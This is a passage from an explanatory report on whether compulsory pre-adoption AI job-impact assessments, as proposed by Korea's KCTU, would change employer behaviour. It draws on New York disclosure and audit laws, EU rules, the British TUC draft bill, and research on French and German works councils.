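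A later review cannot fully replace an estimate before the purchase, because the purchase changes the employer's choices. In the slow case above, buying a robot loses the company 8 million won a year. But once the company has paid the 200 million won, it spends only 30 million a year to run a machine that does 62 million won worth of work, so it would keep the robot. Reassessment is more useful for software on a short subscription, which the company can cancel or renegotiate at renewal.

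## Whether compulsory assessment changes what employers do

No country is known to require what the KCTU asked for, so there is no direct evidence on whether it would work. Experience with the most similar foreign laws suggests that employers can easily ignore a duty to disclose or assess when nobody checks the result. Duties to consult workers have more effect when a court or arbitrator can delay the project. Research on Germany, where workers have some of the strongest consultation rights, finds no clear harm to investment or productivity, but most of it predates today's AI.

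| Duty | When it applies | Does it cover jobs lost to AI? | What workers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State layoff notice | After the employer plans the layoffs | Yes, if the employer reports the cause | Read the notice |
| New York City audit of hiring tools | Before use, then every year | No, only bias by race and sex | Complain to the city |
| EU data protection assessment | Before risky use of personal data | Rarely | Give their views, if the employer asks |
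| EU AI Act notice to workers | Before use of a high-risk system | No | Learn that the system is coming |
| French consultation on new technology | Before introduction | Yes | Give an opinion and ask a court to suspend the project |
| German consultation on major changes | Before the change | Yes | Negotiate, and enforce compensation |
| German co-determination on monitoring technology | Before use | Not directly | Withhold consent until an arbitrator rules |

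### Layoff notices that never mention AI

American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under laws known as WARN acts. In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. The National Law Review counted more than 160 companies that filed notices in roughly the first year, and none had ticked it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports no notices citing AI.

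Perhaps automation really played no part, but that is hard to believe. Suppose it had contributed to layoffs at only 3 percent of these companies and that every company answered honestly. The chance of getting no ticks from 160 companies would be:

$$0.97^{160} \approx 0.008$$

That is less than 1 percent. Companies cite AI much more readily elsewhere. According to Giella, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that U.S. employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 percent of the total. Some employers may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors and play it down to regulators, so neither figure reliably measures how many jobs were cut because of AI.

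Employers can easily answer no because the form does not define how much automation must contribute to a layoff, and an honest yes brings them bad publicity and no benefit. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York's *Senate Bill 8928* (2026) would add the disclosure to the state's layoff law.

California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires employers to include information about AI in layoff notices from July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the duty applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement. An employer with several reasons for a layoff could decide that AI was not a substantial one. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act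 (Again)* notes that the 60-day notice period, size thresholds and penalties stay the same. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill over compliance costs and possible penalties, so Korean employers would be unlikely to welcome even a light reporting duty.

Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026. In Congress, a Democratic and a Republican senator have proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the labor department. These measures cover only layoffs, so they miss employers that stop replacing people who leave. California's law partly makes up for this by ordering a state study of AI's effects on hiring.

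New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would count unfilled posts directly, though Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 27 August. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on jobs and hours lost to AI, jobs it created, and positions they chose not to refill because of it. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size. These would help economists, but workers would learn nothing from them about an AI system their own employer was about to buy.

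### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a recent independent audit. Like the KCTU's proposal, the law requires an assessment before use, but it covers discrimination rather than job loss. Employers must post a summary of the audit online and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides that rate by the rate for the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is:

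$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool, provided that doing so does not break other discrimination laws. A Korean assessment could have the same weakness if an employer could predict 40 job losses, file the report and go ahead without changing its plans.

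For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, as job applicants would, five months after the law took effect. The students found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 5 and 3 percent. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have emailed the notices to applicants or posted them where the students did not find them.

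Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, because the employer decides whether its own tool is covered. The law applies if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Two companies can use the same software, but only a company that says it gives the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count only the employers that comply.

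Companies also have a reason to stay silent. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but an audit that reveals discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 percent of the impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Korean employers could similarly publish assessments that predict no harm and decide that the law doesn't cover awkward projects.

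Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit available up to November 2024 and found 116, covering only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex.

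New York City has done little to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a state audit of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. When state auditors tested the city's complaint line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies that posted audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

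The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a system for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the auditors had found. People rejected by a hiring tool often don't know it was used, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

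Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, though its warning is about the agency's work in general. The city is also studying how algorithmic tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). The city itself does little better than the employers it regulates. City & State New York (2026) reports that state auditors criticized the city for making some risk assessments of its AI tools voluntary and trusting agencies to report which systems they use.

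### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties that look similar to the KCTU's proposal. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. Article 27 requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 for the category that includes workplace systems. Employers therefore have little or no experience with these duties for researchers to study.

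Neither duty covers most job losses. Workplace systems are high-risk if they recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on personal traits or behavior, or monitor performance. This would include software that chose which call center workers to dismiss, but not an AI agent that answered the calls in their place, even if the agent eliminated more jobs.

Article 27 also leaves out most private employers. It applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A carmaker that used AI to evaluate its staff would have to inform them but would not need to assess the effects on their rights.

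Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organizations to complete a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organization describes what it plans to do with the data, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. The maximum fine is 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a far stronger penalty than Korean rules on consultation carry.

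Such an assessment could have dealt with the surveillance dispute at GM Korea. It would usually miss jobs lost to robots, because those losses do not come from the use of workers' personal data. The employer must ask for the views of workers or their representatives only "where appropriate" and does not have to publish the assessment, so a union may never be able to see or use it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies such as delivery platforms to give workers' representatives their data protection assessments, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Pro-worker AI*, an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, called for the same right for all workers. It also called for binding social dialogue on the use of AI and an assessment of fundamental rights before any high-risk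 system goes into use. European employers, like Korean ones, are far from accepting a general duty of this kind. Members of the committee's employers' group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112.

An older EU law comes closer to the KCTU's concern about jobs. Since the 2000s, a directive on information and consultation has required employers above a certain size to discuss threats to employment and decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized. Each country sets the details and penalties. An AI purchase that would cut a department by two-thirds should qualify, but the directive does not require the employer to produce a forecast beforehand.

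### The British unions' draft bill

The closest parallel to the KCTU's proposal is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, which Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) published in April 2024. It would make employers carry out a "workplace AI risk assessment" before using AI to make or support important decisions about workers or job applicants. Employers would also have to consult workers, keep a register of their AI systems and explain decisions to people who asked. A worker could demand that a human reconsider a decision.

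The TUC's bill specifies several things that the KCTU's request does not, including who carries out the assessment and whom the employer must consult. But it is mostly about AI that manages people. It would clearly apply to an employer that used AI to decide whom to dismiss, but it might not apply to one that bought a robot to do someone's work, because the robot would not make a decision about that person. Korean lawmakers who copied the bill would have to extend it to cover the loss of tasks and jobs.

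The TUC's bill is only a proposal. The OECD notes that a separate bill calling for compulsory AI impact assessments was reintroduced in the British Parliament in March 2025, and that the government has promised consultation before new surveillance technology enters workplaces.

American unions put more emphasis on bargaining. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, published a statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that calls for labor and management to negotiate the adoption of new technology. It also calls for advance notice of job cuts and for testing AI systems before and during use. Weykamp (2026) explains in *Punching In* that unions may have to win such protections one contract at a time because federal rules are unlikely. Actors and writers won some limits on AI through their contracts in 2023.

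### Consultation that can stop a project in France

French employers with at least 50 staff must consult a works council, an elected body that represents all employees, before introducing new technology. The council can bring in an expert, and the employer pays most of the cost. The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it uses an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats its opinion as negative, but the employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

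This is only a duty to consult, but courts can enforce it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but the court found that it had begun to introduce the tools because employees were already using them. The court set a penalty of 1,000 euros a day for each breach.

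The case settles whether a trial counts as adoption, which the KCTU's proposal leaves open. It also shows that workers can have some power to delay without a veto. The French time limits address ITIF's worry that a required procedure could become an open-ended permit system. But a single ruling cannot show how most employers behave, and some probably treat the month as a formality.

### German works councils

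German law gives works councils more power. Employees can elect one at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, whether or not they belong to a union. The Works Constitution Act requires management to tell the council in good time about planned technology and new ways of working, and to discuss the effects on employees while the plans can still change. Lawmakers added AI to this rule by name in 2021. They also dropped the requirement that a council prove it needs an AI expert before hiring one at the employer's expense.

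The penalty for failing to inform the works council is at most 10,000 euros. But the council has a much stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, which management cannot introduce without the council's agreement. If they disagree, a conciliation board decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who can break a tie. The courts apply this right to any system capable of monitoring people, even if management does not plan to use it that way. Most office software records what its users do, so works councils have a say over much of it.

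This co-determination right covers surveillance, not jobs. A works council cannot legally reject an AI tool just because it will replace people, but it can delay agreement on the privacy rules while it asks for retraining or a job guarantee. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring that required the council's agreement. A Korean rule that applies when employers adopt AI could also miss such informal use.

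A different part of the act covers job losses. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must inform and consult the council before a major operational change, such as a large job cut or fundamentally new working methods. The two sides try to agree on whether, when and how to make the change. The council cannot block it, but it can usually insist on a "social plan" that compensates workers for their losses. If the two sides can't agree on the compensation, the conciliation board sets it. An employer that goes ahead without trying to negotiate may owe the affected workers extra compensation.

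At the imaginary call center discussed earlier, a German works council could demand talks while management was still planning to buy the AI agent, and could probably delay a system that recorded the remaining workers' calls. But it could not save the 40 jobs by refusing consent. Regional labor courts disagree about whether a council can get an order to stop a major change while talks continue, so its power to delay depends partly on where the company is.

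### What studies of works councils found

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) combines a large 2016 survey of German workplaces with records of their employees. Workplaces with a works council had somewhat less digital technology than comparable ones without. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, which suggests that councils favor machines that spare people heavy labor. This matches Park Sang-man's wish to send robots into dangerous jobs first.

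*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023), a broader European comparison, gives a more favorable picture. In a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces, those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as size and industry. The two studies cover different countries and technologies, so they do not necessarily conflict. Neither is an experiment, and companies with works councils may differ in ways that the surveys did not record.

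Companies might invest less if works councils used their power to extract concessions after the companies had paid for new equipment. *Do Works Councils Inhibit Investment?* (Addison, Schank, Schnabel and Wagner, 2007) tested this by following German workplaces over time and comparing those that gained or lost a council with similar ones that did not. It found no sign that forming a council reduced investment. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that any delay will drive investment away, although it covers the 1990s and early 2000s, when automation moved more slowly.

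The effect of a works council on productivity seems to change as the council gets older. *The Dynamic Effects of Works Councils on Labour Productivity* (Müller and Stegmaier, 2017) tracked the same West German workplaces before and after they set up councils. Productivity was lower than expected for the first five years and then rose steadily. Managers and councils may need time to learn to work together, or workers may tend to form councils when a company is already in trouble. In either case, a Korean government that judged a new assessment law after two years might reject it too soon.

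Works councils seem to protect people who already have jobs. *Works Councils and Separations* (Hirsch, Schank and Schnabel, 2010) used linked records of German employers and their staff, and found that workers were less likely to leave a workplace with a council, either for another job or for unemployment. The benefits differed between groups of workers, and the study concludes that councils to some extent serve a particular clientele. This supports Korean critics' warning that a procedure run by existing staff may neglect people looking for work.

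Germany's experience with robots was similar. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Südekum and Wößner, 2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but growth in services made up for the loss. Workers already in manufacturing were no more likely to lose their jobs, since many moved to new tasks with the same employer. Factory jobs therefore fell largely because firms hired fewer new workers. The study did not separate the effect of works councils from that of dismissal law or a strong export economy.

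*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews this research and similar work on employee representatives on company boards. It finds zero or slightly positive effects on companies and workers. One explanation it offers is that these laws give workers little real authority. Supporters of the KCTU's proposal can cite the review to show that such rights do little harm, but it also suggests that the benefits would be modest.

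Finland offers a closer test of a mild duty. In 1991 it gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or an advisory council, mainly to improve communication with management. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared companies above and below that size before and after the law. Productivity, company survival and capital per worker rose slightly, so the law did not discourage investment. Job security and wages improved little, if at all.

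### Which features seem to matter

Someone other than the employer has to be able to check whether the duty applies. In New York City, employers decide this for themselves, so nobody knows how many comply. A Korean law could avoid this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement for each major AI purchase, even if only to explain why no full assessment was needed. The labor ministry could then inspect a sample. With a public or at least a central register, researchers would not have to search company websites for hundreds of hours, and an employer could not quietly replace an old forecast with a new one.

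Penalties matter less if inspectors never check whether employers comply. New York City's maximum fine is larger than the one German employers face for failing to inform a works council, but a German council is inside the workplace, where it can see what management is doing, and it can take the employer to court. Korean workers could more easily enforce an assessment law if they had a similar right, because the labor ministry could not monitor every purchase of an AI system.

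Workers also need to see the assessment. EU law backs data protection assessments with heavy penalties but gives most employees no right to read them. Employers have fair reasons to protect prices and trade secrets, so the law could let them remove those but require them to disclose expected changes in hours, staffing and monitoring. France and Germany also provide a right to an expert, which is useful because few call center workers can judge a supplier's claims about accuracy. According to the OECD, workers whose employers consult them about new technology are more positive about AI's effect on their work. Employers with good labor relations are probably more likely to consult, so consultation may explain only part of this difference.

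The power to delay a system briefly seems to influence employers more than a duty to publish. An employer that can't switch on a system until it has finished the assessment and heard the workers' views has a reason to start the assessment early. The French limit of one or two months would be manageable for robots that Hyundai plans years in advance, but a greater burden for a monthly software subscription. A law might therefore require the delay only when an employer expects the system to affect many workers.

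Small firms are hard to reach under any of these laws. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, because workers must organize the election themselves and those in small workplaces seldom do. France's duty begins at 50 employees, and New York's unsigned bill covers unlisted businesses only if they have more than 50. A supplier could reduce small employers' costs by giving them a ready-made description of its system, but it would not know how many people each customer planned to replace. DLA Piper warns New York employers not to assume that a supplier's audit satisfies the law.

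### Whether German results apply to Korea

German works councils usually do not bargain over wages, and they may not call strikes. Unions negotiate pay, mostly for whole industries, which keeps the most bitter conflicts out of the council. In Korea, a company's own union, or its branch of an industrial union, generally bargains over pay and can strike. Where a union represents most of the workforce, it also chooses the workers' representatives on the labor-management council, so the people who read an assessment there could later use it in wage talks.

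*Works Councils and Collective Bargaining in Germany* (Hübler and Jirjahn, 2003) suggests that this difference matters. In manufacturing workplaces in the state of Lower Saxony, works councils were associated with higher productivity only where a collective agreement already settled wages. Elsewhere, councils seem to have spent more effort on winning higher pay. Korean bargaining takes place mostly at individual companies, so Korea might see less of the productivity gain and more conflict over how to share the savings from AI.

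Korea might benefit in other ways, however. A strong company union can act on an assessment without waiting for anyone to form a works council. Korean law already requires labor-management councils in all but small workplaces, so coverage would formally be more automatic than in Germany. And where relations are as hostile as they have been over Hyundai's robots, an agreed timetable for information and talks could remove one cause of strikes. The German evidence cannot show whether that would happen, because it comes from workplaces where management and employee representatives had usually dealt with each other under the same rules for years.

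The German studies also measure the effect of an entire institution, with elections, paid time for representatives and access to courts. A single compulsory report would be a much smaller change. Its costs and benefits would probably both be lower, and Korean unions cannot expect it to give them the level of influence seen in Germany.

Korea could find out more by introducing the duty in stages. If it began with companies that have at least 300 employees, researchers could compare those just above the limit with those just below it, as the study of Finland did. They could check whether companies required to assess their AI systems dismissed fewer people, offered more retraining, hired fewer beginners or bought less technology. Some employers might stay at 299 employees to avoid the rule, which would distort the comparison and confirm one of ITIF's complaints about laws that depend on company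 size. For the comparison to be useful, the government would need to record staffing and AI use in both groups before the law took effect.
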